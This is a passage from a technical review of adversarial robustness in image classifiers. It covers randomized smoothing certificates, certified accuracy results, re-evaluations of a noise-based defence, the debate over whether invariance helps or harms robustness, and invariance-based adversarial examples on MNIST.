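To derive the radius, suppose f classifies a fraction p of the noisy copies of x as "cat", and an attacker moves the image by δ, so the cloud of noisy copies is now centred at x + δ. We know nothing else about f, so we have to assume the worst case, in which its wrong answers lie where they most reduce the fraction classified as "cat" after the move. These are the places where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. The ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's rises steadily in the direction of δ, so in the worst case all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary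 at right angles to δ.

For a flat boundary, a vote share of p means that x is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from it. After the attack, the image is closer by the length of δ, and the share of votes for "cat" is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which means as long as

‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise of 0.5 and a 99% vote, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for "cat", the certified radius is only slightly lower, because a sample that large gives a precise estimate of the true share. If the user tests just 100 copies and 99 vote for "cat", the true share might be as low as 91%, and the radius falls to about 0.67.

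This is Ford and colleagues' formula with the sign reversed, since a 1% error rate is a 99% vote. In their work it gives the distance to the original network's nearest error if the boundary is flat, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' work it gives a minimum distance for changing the result of the vote, whatever the boundary's shape. The original network may still have an adversarial example right next to the image. For example, the thin sheet of errors described above would make the network fail at a distance of 0.01 but account for only about 0.04% of the votes.

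The proof therefore supports only a restricted form of the noise view. A network that tolerates noise is useful for building a robust classifier, but the proof shows robustness only for the vote, not for the network by itself. The proof also covers only changes within an ℓ2 ball. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full 255 steps or a thousand values by 8 steps each. An attack that changes every value in a 224 by 224 image by 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 12, far larger than the radii these methods usually certify.

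### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results were the best of their time, but later methods have improved on them considerably, mainly by removing noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) removed the noise with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise. Using an ordinary pretrained classifier, they certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous record.

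A denoiser makes mistakes, however, so the classifier receives images that differ from those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that causes the most damaging of these mistakes and train the classifier on the resulting images. Their figures are among the highest published for ImageNet.

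| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

No single classifier achieves a whole column, because each row uses whichever noise level works best at that radius. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. In the 2019 work, accuracy on clean images was 67% for the classifier in the first row and 44% for the one in the last. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 79% for the two smaller radii and 68% for the two larger ones, so clean accuracy still falls at larger radii, but by less. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is several points, and their lead over Carlini and colleagues' 71% at a radius of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

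On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 46.6% of images at a radius of 1.0, even though CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand. They used different networks for the two datasets, but image size probably matters too. Cohen and colleagues argue that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under more noise per pixel, which allows a larger σ and therefore a larger radius.

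Certification takes a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a tenth as many noisy copies, but each copy must pass through a denoiser with 552 million parameters as well as a classifier. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, adds that the memory needed for so many copies limits the size of the models that can be certified.

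Giving an answer without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was 65% accurate. But it abstained on 12% of images, and an attacker can raise this rate by finding perturbations that split the vote.

Several groups have tried to reduce the computation needed for certification. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to denoise and classify in a single step. They report beating earlier diffusion-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3% on average, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation at run time. Other methods save computation by weakening the guarantee or changing its basis. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers faster certificates with a "marginal" guarantee, which holds on average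 over inputs but not for each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

Certificates are also possible without noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of up to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The gap between the network's top two class scores then gives a safe radius after one pass, with no risk of sampling error. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, they certified 22.4% of images, with 41.0% accuracy on clean ones. This is well short of the 64% from smoothing, so noise currently appears to be the better route to certified accuracy at this radius for anyone who has the compute for the votes and can accept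 a small chance of error.

### A noise-based defence without a certificate

Because this takes so much computation, a method that needs less is attractive. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, were inspired by the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. Their network receives a stack of copies of the image at four resolutions, all with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, and classifies the whole stack in one pass. Classifiers attached to its intermediate layers also classify the image, and a rule combines the results so that no single overconfident layer can decide the outcome. They reason that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still classify it as a dog.

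The reported results were remarkable for a method without adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. A little adversarial training raised it to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Perturbations aimed at a particular class also tended to look like that class to a person, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

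In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the networks from the public code and tested them with attacks designed for this defence.

| Evaluation, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, AutoAttack | 72% | 48% |
| Retrained networks, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Retrained networks, stronger attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

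Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation let perturbations exceed the 8/255 limit by up to 20 times, and argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that stay within it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected figures. By these figures, the defence is still more robust than ordinary networks, whose accuracy under attack usually falls to around zero, but it has lost most of the robustness originally claimed.

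According to Zhang and colleagues, the randomness and the combining rule made the loss so jagged that AutoAttack could not follow its gradient to nearby errors. The adversarial examples still existed, but the test missed them. AutoAttack is therefore only a minimum test, as Croce and Hein intended, and a randomised defence that passes it may still be weak. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images per dataset, but a fall of 34 to 51 points is far too large to be sampling error. They could not retest the adversarially trained versions because neither the models nor their training code was public.

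## The view that imposed invariance makes small attacks easier

The defences described so far were at worst ineffective, but some researchers argue that invariance can do harm. They reason that a classifier that has to ignore shifts or rotations must also ignore some of the differences between classes, and that the remaining differences may be tiny. In the earlier two-pixel example, mirror invariance cut the distance from an original image to the boundary from 2 to 1.41. Singla and colleagues found an example in which this reduction grows with the size of the image.

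### The shrinking margin

Their task is the earlier one-pixel example, in which one class is a white dot (+1), the other is a black dot (−1), and the margin is 2. The classifier must now also give the same answer wherever the dot is shifted. The shifts are circular, so a pixel that leaves one edge returns at the opposite edge.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Scale the weights w so that their overall length is 1, which makes differences between totals equal to distances. Over all the shifts of an image x, each pixel value visits every position once, so

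average of w·x over all shifts = (average weight) × (sum of the pixels in x)

If every shift of an image is on the same side of the threshold, the average is on that side too. A shift-invariant linear classifier therefore can't separate two images with the same total brightness, however different they look. The margin also can't be wider than the gap between the two classes' averages. With d pixels and an overall length of 1, the average weight is largest when all the weights are equal, at 1/√d. The pixels sum to +1 in one image and −1 in the other, so the widest possible margin is

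(1 − (−1)) / √d = 2/√d

| Image size | Margin without invariance | Margin with invariance | Distance an attacker must move the invariant classifier's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 | 2 | 0.071 | 0.036 |
| 32 by 32 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 224 by 224 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

On the smallest image, an attacker can change the label from "white" to "black" by lowering every pixel by just over 1/784, or about 0.0013. The white dot is still there, and no person would notice the change.

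This doesn't contradict Chen and Zhu's theorem that invariance widens the margin, because the theorem covers all the shifted images. The ordinary classifier looks at a single pixel, so an image with the dot anywhere else lies exactly on that classifier's boundary. The invariant classifier's 0.07 is better than the ordinary classifier's 0 on the shifted images but much worse than the ordinary classifier's 2 on the original pair.

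Invariance also makes the task far easier to learn. Chen and Zhu prove an upper limit on the error rate for new images. If the dots appear in random positions and the network trains on n images, the main term of this limit is 2/√n for the invariant network and 56/√n for the ordinary one. To bring it down to 10%, the invariant network needs 400 images and the ordinary one about 314,000. (The second figure is far too pessimistic, since only 1,568 different images exist, but the ordinary network does have to learn about each position separately.)

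Invariance alone need only reduce the margin from 1 to 0.71. A white-dot image and a black-dot image with their dots in different places are 1.41 apart, whatever the image size. A classifier that adds the brightest pixel value to the darkest and answers "white" if the total is positive is invariant to every shift. To change its answer, an attacker has to move either image by 0.71, half the distance between them. The margin falls the rest of the way to 0.07 because the classifier with that margin is linear, and it remains open whether a neural network would learn something better.

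### What very wide networks learn

Singla and colleagues answer this for infinitely wide networks. As a network gets wider, each weight moves less during training, and in the limit a fixed formula, the neural tangent kernel, describes the trained network. The kernel measures how similar any two images are for that network. The network's score for a new image is a weighted sum of that image's similarities to the training images.

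The two training images are opposites, so the score is proportional to the new image's similarity to the white-dot image minus its similarity to the black-dot image. In a two-layer fully connected network, the non-linear parts of the two similarities cancel, leaving only the new image's value at the dot's position, and the margin is 2.

A convolutional network that averages over positions at the end compares a new image with a training image by averaging the similarity of every pair of patches, one from each image. The same cancellation happens within each pair. Every pixel of the new image is multiplied by every pixel of the training image equally often, so only the product of the two images' total brightnesses remains. The network therefore learns the linear brightness rule, with a margin of 2/√d.

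The proof covers only two-layer networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), trained on one image and its negative. But when Singla and colleagues trained networks of ordinary width on the dots, the attacks succeeded at about the predicted distances, close to 1 for the fully connected network and 1/√d for the convolutional one. So at least on this task, training didn't produce the more robust invariant rule.

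### Tests on real images

Singla and colleagues then compared networks on five standard datasets. They measured invariance by consistency, which is how often a network's output stays the same when an image is shifted at random.

| Dataset | Less invariant networks (consistency) | More invariant networks (consistency) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of digits and clothes) | Fully connected (16–21%) | One convolutional layer (100% by design) |
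| CIFAR-10 | Sparse-MLP (29%), AlexNet (35%) | Five ResNets (over 75%) |
| ImageNet, convolutional networks | AlexNet (78%) | The others tested (over 85%) |
| ImageNet, transformers and ResNets | Two vision transformers (78% and 84%) | Two ResNets (87% and 88%) |

Sparse-MLP is a fully connected network. AlexNet is an early convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, while ResNets are deeper and average over positions. Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn which ones to relate to each other.

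In every row, the less invariant networks were more robust to PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, they were less accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attacks grew. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under attack, especially under large ones.

But these networks differ in many ways besides invariance. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared a transformer and a ResNet of similar size (22 and 25 million parameters) and almost equal accuracy on ImageNet. With adversarial training, the transformer had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet had 26.4%. When they replaced the ResNet's activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies, with the smoother one that transformers use, its accuracy under attack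 also reached 35.5%.

The new activation function doesn't make a ResNet less shift-invariant, so invariance can't explain that nine-point gap. Without adversarial training, the transformer had a small advantage against very weak attacks (22.1% to 17.8% at a limit of 0.001), but both networks scored zero at 4/255. Bai and colleagues also found that the transformer's large lead against an attack that pastes textured patches onto images came from its data augmentation. A ResNet trained with two of the same kinds of augmentation scored higher than the transformer, 52.4% to 47.7%.

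Comparing architectures is therefore weak evidence about invariance. Singla and colleagues ran a much better test on MNIST by varying the invariance of a single design. Their network has one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is effectively fully connected. Padding the image with a wrapped-around copy of itself lets the same filters slide to more positions without adding any weights. Consistency rose from 18% with no padding to 38% with 20 pixels and 98% with 28, and the more invariant networks were less robust. This is good evidence that shift invariance itself can reduce robustness, though only for a very simple network on an easy dataset.

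### When the effect disappears

Singla and colleagues suspected that shifts do harm by adding new directions in which the training data vary. To test this, they made two artificial datasets in which each signal has 2,000 values. The first contains random signals at right angles to each other, and shifted copies of even one signal span all 2,000 dimensions. The second contains sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions.

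The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example, so higher numbers mean more robustness.

| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

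Shift-invariant networks are not always fragile. On the waves, the shift-invariant network is the more robust one, by a factor of two to three. Every wave averages to zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier couldn't separate the classes, and the convolutional network must have learned a non-linear rule.

A further test suggests that the number of dimensions matters mainly through the margin. Singla and colleagues widened the margin between the classes by giving all the signals in a class a shared component. Without it, going from 50 to 200 signals per class lowered the fully connected network's average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With the largest shared component, the extra dimensions lowered it only from 0.181 to 0.170. They call their explanation tentative, which seems right for experiments on artificial signals.

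### A claimed trade-off between rotations and pixel attacks

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) makes the broader claim that improving either spatial or adversarial robustness reduces the other. It presents a theorem and a large set of experiments.

The theorem concerns artificial inputs with a label y of +1 or −1. The first coordinate, x₀, equals the label with probability p, which is at least one half. Each of the other d coordinates carries only a faint trace of the label:

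xₜ = 2cₜy/√d + random noise of size 1

The signs cₜ, each +1 or −1, come from a cyclic code, a family of patterns that are shifted copies of one another. Any two patterns in this code differ in at least three-eighths of their positions. Adding up all the coordinates with the right signs gives the correct label about 97% of the time. After a shift, the signs no longer match the coordinates, and the same rule is correct at most 85% of the time.

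The transformations shift the d coordinates by multiples of m and leave x₀ alone. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 4/√d, enough to turn an average of +2/√d into −2/√d, so the d coordinates look exactly as they would for the opposite label. A classifier that gets these altered inputs right must therefore get many unaltered ones wrong. If its accuracy is at least 1 − η under every permitted attack, Kamath and colleagues prove that its accuracy after a random shift lies between

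(1 − m/d)(1 − η) and 1 − (m/d)(1 − ηp/(1 − p))

At m = d/2, these limits are (1 − η)/2 and ½ + ½ηp/(1 − p). Both approach one half as p approaches one half and η approaches zero, so Kamath and colleagues conclude that a classifier with high adversarial robustness would do no better than chance on shifted inputs.

But p and η can't approach those values together. Making no change counts as a permitted attack, so the classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs must be at least 1 − η. The proof limits that accuracy to at most ηp/(1 − p), so η must be at least 1 − p. When p is near one half, every classifier is therefore wrong about half the time under attack. With the smallest possible η, the upper limit at m = d/2 is (1 + p)/2, which is never below 75%.

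The trade-off is avoidable here. If p is 0.9 and d is large, a classifier that uses only x₀ is right 90% of the time on the original inputs, under attack, and after any shift.

The parameter m is the size of each step, so there are only d/m different shifts, including no shift at all, and a larger m gives a smaller set. Kamath and colleagues also interpret m as the range of the transformations, so that m = d/4 stands for 90-degree rotations and m = d/2 for 180-degree ones. Since the limits fall as m rises, they conclude that larger transformations do more harm. But m = d/4 gives four shifts, which correspond to all the quarter turns, and m = d/2 gives only two, which correspond to upright and upside down.

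The upper limit falls because a random shift leaves the input unchanged with probability m/d, and the proof limits accuracy only on unchanged inputs and allows perfect accuracy on the rest. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a wider range of transformations reduces robustness more, and the case for the trade-off depends on the experiments.

### The experiments in both directions

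Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks and Cohen and Welling's rotation-equivariant networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They added random rotations to the training data, widening the range in 30-degree steps from 0 to ±180 degrees. As the range widened, the networks' predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD attacks. The average distance from an unrotated image to the decision boundary also shrank. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with the full range of rotations, an attack of only 2/255 changed the prediction on more than half the images. Random shifts, alone or combined with rotations, had a similar effect.

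In the other direction, they adversarially trained networks against larger and larger attacks, up to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets. The networks resisted pixel attacks better, but their answers changed more often when the images were rotated or shifted. TRADES, another method of adversarial training, gave the same pattern. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a related difficulty on MNIST, where learning invariance to pixel noise together with invariance to small rotations and shifts became harder as the noise limit grew.

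As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues propose a curriculum called CuSP, which makes both tasks harder in stages. Whenever the training schedule lowers the learning rate, the rotation range increases (from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees) and so does the attack limit (from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255). These are the results for one convolutional network, VGG16, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy after random rotation |
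|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, on rotated images | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 0.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 45.8% | 81.0% | 33.2% |
| Curriculum | 36.0% | 65.0% | 61.4% |

Training for the two kinds of robustness one after the other doesn't work, because the network loses whichever it learned first. The curriculum beats simultaneous training in every column of the table. Raising only the attack limit in stages, with the full rotation range from the start, gave 62.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.1% on rotated ones, so most of the benefit on these two measures comes from introducing strong attacks gradually. The curriculum is only a partial remedy, since accuracy under attack is still nine points below that of adversarial training alone, and accuracy on rotated images is 23 points below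 the best in the table.

The experiments show a trade-off for these networks, but not that invariance causes it. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are upright, so rotating them gives a network many more views to learn with the same number of weights. Simultaneous training reached only 54.6% accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that the network performed poorly on the task as a whole, and a larger network might show a smaller trade-off.

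### Why the 2025 result points the other way

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports the opposite, that equivariant networks resist pixel attacks far better than ordinary ones. The three sets of experiments differ in several respects:

| | *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* | Singla and colleagues | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Architecture | Architecture or padding | Range of rotations and shifts in training |
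| Main invariance | Quarter turns, sometimes scale | Shifts | Rotations up to 180 degrees, shifts |
| Attack | FGSM and PGD | PGD | PGD |
| Capacity | 4 or 10 layers, sometimes with extra branches | Equal in the padding test, otherwise varied | The same within each comparison |
| Baseline | Ordinary convolutional network | Less shift-invariant network | Same network with less augmentation |

The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the augmentation differed. Kamath and colleagues found that a given network, equivariant or not, becomes less robust as it trains on wider rotations. An equivariant network could start out more robust than an ordinary one and still lose robustness as the rotations widen.

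The effect also depends on the choice of symmetry and baseline. In the dot example, invariance to quarter turns reduces the margin much less than invariance to shifts does. The dot can reach only four positions, so the invariant margin is 2/√4 = 1, whatever the size of the image. The ordinary networks in the 2025 comparison are convolutional, so they already have much of the shift invariance that Singla and colleagues blame. Adding invariance to quarter turns needn't make them much less robust.

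These differences could explain why Wang and colleagues found no large loss, but they don't explain the large gain in accuracy under PGD. Results varied by less than one point on average over five training runs, so the gain isn't due to chance. Extra capacity may help the designs with more branches, but it seems unlikely to explain a gain this large, since Bai and colleagues' ResNet had 25 million parameters and still scored zero at 4/255 without adversarial training.

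Attack strength is the most likely explanation, since Wang and colleagues did not test their networks with AutoAttack. They also found that going from four fully equivariant layers to ten raised accuracy under PGD by 10 to 30 points at moderate attack sizes. They attribute this to gradient smoothing that accumulates across layers, but the same pattern would appear if PGD simply worked less well on the deeper network. Testing the 2025 designs with AutoAttack and an attack adapted to them, with an ordinary network of equal size as the baseline, would largely settle the question. If the equivariant networks' accuracy fell to near zero under these attacks, there would be no large gain to explain.

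## The view that models already ignore too much

Singla and colleagues' networks were designed to ignore shifts, which made them ignore some differences between classes too. Other researchers argue that ordinary networks already ignore far too much, and that training them to resist small perturbations can make this worse. In an ordinary adversarial example, an irrelevant change to the input alters the model's answer. These researchers are concerned with invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the model keeps its answer even though the input has changed enough to make that answer wrong. For instance, a model might still answer "3" after someone redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5.

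*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* uses an artificial task in which one flaw causes two kinds of adversarial example. The classifier has to distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, but it computes distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. If an inner point's ten ignored coordinates are zero, changing one of them to 0.83 increases its true distance to √(1² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.3, which puts it on the outer sphere. The classifier still computes a distance of 1 and labels the new point "inner", so the new point is an invariance-based adversarial example relative to the original. The new point is also an ordinary adversarial example relative to an outer point whose ignored coordinates are zero, because moving from that outer point to the new one changes the classifier's label from "outer"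 to "inner" although both points are on the outer sphere.

### Swapping the content of an image

An ordinary network discards information as it goes, which makes it hard to find out what it ignores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that can also run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values. For ImageNet, the classifier uses only 1,000 of these numbers, the class scores, and the researchers call the rest "nuisance variables". The network classified images about as well as a standard 18-layer ResNet, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%.

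They then altered images in three steps:

1. Run photograph A forwards and keep its class scores.
2. Run photograph B forwards and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the 1,000 scores it had given A. This worked for almost any pair of images, on both MNIST and ImageNet. A 152-layer ResNet can't run backwards, so for that network they searched for images with nearly matching scores and found the same thing. (A later section returns to such matched inputs, called model metamers.)

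A network that reduces a photograph to 1,000 numbers must give many images the same scores, but it is surprising that clear pictures of quite different things can share them. The new image is also an ordinary adversarial example starting from B, because it still looks like B but gets A's label. The result therefore doesn't establish a separate weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues themselves note that, without a limit on the size of the change, the two failures differ only in the choice of starting image.

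### Why they blame the loss

Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose every training digit has one extra white pixel at its left edge, and the pixel's position identifies the digit. A network that uses only this pixel can bring the loss close to zero, which leaves almost no training signal for learning the digits' shapes.

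Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write y for the label, x for the image, s for the class scores and n for the nuisance variables. Because the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The last term measures how much the nuisance variables add to what the scores reveal about the digit. Cross-entropy training raises only I(y; s). If the extra pixel is enough to maximise I(y; s), everything the shape reveals about the digit can stay in n, unused. Something like this happened even on ordinary digits, where a second classifier trained on the nuisance variables alone was more accurate than the network's own scores.

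Their alternative loss trains the second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables. The network's loss falls when those predictions are wrong, so the network has to move the class information into its scores. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed about the same, and swapping nuisance variables now changed only the style of the handwriting.

A harder test used digits with a planted clue, either the extra pixel or a background texture that matched the class. All the networks made almost no errors with the clue in place. At test time, the researchers removed the pixel or shuffled the textures.

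| Network and loss | Errors, pixel removed | Errors, textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, alternative loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of almost 38% compares the last row with the ResNet. Compared with the same network trained with the ordinary loss, the gain is 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the textures. This improvement is real and supports the diagnosis, but a network that gets 60% of digits wrong is still relying heavily on the texture. The theory doesn't rule this out. It shows that, under some assumptions about how the data change, the scores contain all the class information, but not that the highest score will still belong to the right class.

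### When distance and meaning disagree

Limiting the size of the change to an input allows a sharper distinction between the two failures. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to x, or ⊥ if x is too garbled to label. Let x be an input that the model f classifies correctly, and let x* be an altered input within a distance ε of x.

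- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

The first definition assumes that no change within ε alters the true label. If that holds, the second kind cannot occur within ε. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε makes the usual defence sufficient, because the distance between two images doesn't match the difference in their meaning.

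One of their examples is a photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is almost invisible. Adding noise of size 20 therefore moves the image farther from the original than pasting the pineapple does, though the image still shows a goldfinch. A model trained to be robust up to a distance of 18 may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch, but a model that is robust up to 20 must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

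This shows that a size limit is a poor way to specify what we want, but not that every model must fail in one way or the other. A model trained with the limit of 18 could also happen to be right about the noisy goldfinch, and people get both pictures right.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that the obvious remedy, a measure of distance that fits the classes, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance "aligned" if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given an aligned distance, you could store one example of each class and label any new image by its nearest stored example. The label would always be right, so ten stored examples would be enough to classify every handwritten digit. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, you could get an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same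 label and 1 if they don't.

The lemma rules out a shortcut, but a defence needs much less than alignment. It needs only a region around each image in which the label stays the same, and an imperfect distance measure might describe such regions far better than ℓ2 does.

### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks withstood large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for the image of a different digit that matched it most closely after a small rotation, shift or rescaling. It then altered the test digit to look more like that image. One version changed as few pixels as possible (the ℓ0 norm counts altered pixels), and another changed any pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the full brightness range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

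Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Change to the digit | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Few pixels (26 of 784 on average) | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

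The researchers then measured how often networks gave the new label to digits that the automated attacks had successfully changed. Binary-ABS, a published defence, has 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks of size 0.4.

| Network | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

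The middle column is based on only about 21 digits, and the undefended network does badly on them too. Still, every defended network tested did worse than the undefended one on all three attacks. In another series of adversarially trained networks, agreement with people fell as the training limit rose.

The most quoted result concerns a network with a mathematical certificate. For 87% of test digits, the network provably gives the original label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its answers matched people's labels on 60% of the automated examples according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section, and on 12% of the handmade ones. These figures follow almost directly from the first table. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changed its answer would match them about 63% and 12% of the time.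 The certificate is valid, but changes of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter which digit people see, so a network should not give the same answer under all of them.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* describes an easy way for a network to give the same answer under such large changes. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black (0) or white (1), so a network can round each pixel first. A change of 0.4 to a fully black or white pixel then has no effect, because 0.4 rounds to 0 and 0.6 rounds to 1. But people can see a stroke drawn at 0.4 brightness, and such a stroke can turn a 1 into a 4 without changing the rounded image.

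Accuracy on test digits doesn't reveal the problem, because those digits are as clean as the training ones. Tramèr and colleagues blame "overly robust features", which predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but don't determine what people see. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST. In their mathematical version, the true label depends on one feature, which a change of just over 0.5 can reverse. A second feature matches the label 99% of the time, but only because the dataset has been curated, and reversing it takes a change of 1. Measured against the dataset's labels, a classifier that uses only the second feature is 99% accurate under every attack up to 0.99. Yet an attacker can make it disagree with people on every input by reversing the first feature.

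### Is MNIST a special case?

This example also suggests that varying the second feature during training could help, because the classifier then can't rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that data augmentation may therefore ease both failures. When they added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

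In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained directly on the altered digits. They found the program's automatic labels unreliable and asked ten people to relabel 500 examples. An ordinary network scored 0% under PGD and matched people on 80% of handmade examples. Adversarial training raised the PGD score to 88.9% but lowered the match with people to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of adversarial example at once gave a better balance, 79% and 71%, though the PGD score was ten points lower than with adversarial training alone and the match with people was still below the ordinary network's.

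Critics can also reply that the limits in these experiments are very large. A change of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or 0.031. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in each dataset below. The figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets.

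| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on such changes. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible in principle on these images.

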